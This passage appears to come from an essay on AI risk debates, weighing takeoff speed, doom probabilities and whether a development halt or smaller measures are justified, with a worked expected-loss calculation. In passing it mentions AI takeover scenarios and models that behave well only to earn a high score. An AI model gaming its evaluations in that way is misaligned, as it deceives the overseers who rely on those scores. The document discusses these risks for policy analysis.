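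The danger has therefore become more visible and more people are working on it, as Shlegeris expected of a slow takeoff. If anyone took him to mean that visible danger would leave plenty of time, that is less clearly right, since Christiano and Amodei were both talking about 6 to 12 months by the autumn of 2026. The advice to look for neglected problems still seems good, because companies have strong reasons to stop their agents from breaking into other companies but weaker reasons to find out whether a model behaves well only to get a high score.

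### Do the differences change what anyone should do?

Bensinger thinks the disagreement over whether the risk of doom is 20 to 50 percent or far higher matters much less than what the two sides have in common. Shlegeris had told him that MacAskill also considered the situation scary and the companies reckless. Bensinger concluded that they probably agreed on most of what MIRI cares about, including that governments should get involved and monitor computing power, and that the world might need a slowdown or halt at some point.

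Shlegeris accepted that these weaker claims were the main ones relevant to decisions. But he said that the book had emphasized a much stronger claim, and that reviewers were entitled to respond to it. He also thinks the details affect what people should do. Because of his hopes for the period before superintelligence, he finds smaller measures much more promising than a halt.

Collier similarly argues that "details matter" for both research and policy, because even mildly different stories of AI takeover lead to substantively different agendas. For example, money spent on studying present AIs is wasted if people can learn nothing from them about superintelligence.

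MacAskill also worries about how the strongest message affects people who might help. He once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The person took the risk very seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea, and MacAskill made no progress. One conversation proves little, but it shows how support for one measure can reduce support for another.

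A rough calculation suggests that both sides should support small measures, but that the case for a halt depends on the size of the risk and the harm the halt would do. Here, doom counts as a loss of 100 units. A small measure that does 1 unit of harm and removes a tenth of the risk reduces the expected loss by 2 units if the risk is 20 percent and by 9.5 if it is 95 percent, so it is worthwhile at either level. A halt that does 30 units of harm and removes four-fifths of the risk reduces the expected loss by 16 units at 20 percent, which isn't enough to justify it, and by 40 at 50 percent, which is. Bensinger could reply that 30 units is far too high, since a halt only postpones the benefits of AI, whereas extinction is permanent. If the halt does 10 units of harm, it is worthwhile even at 20 percent.

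That answer works for the halt but not for every measure. If alignment is so hard that the small measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, it saves less than 1 unit even when doom is 95 percent likely, and the money and political effort it requires should go elsewhere. The probability of doom matters less here than how much risk the measure would remove, which depends on the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

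Much of the current debate over pacing seems to be about speed. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, links many disagreements about whether pacing is needed to how fast people expect AI to advance by default. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. She asks how many years of progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI did all the scientists' intellectual work. People who answer "two" and "a hundred" could agree about everything in alignment research and still disagree about whether Congress can wait until next year before acting.
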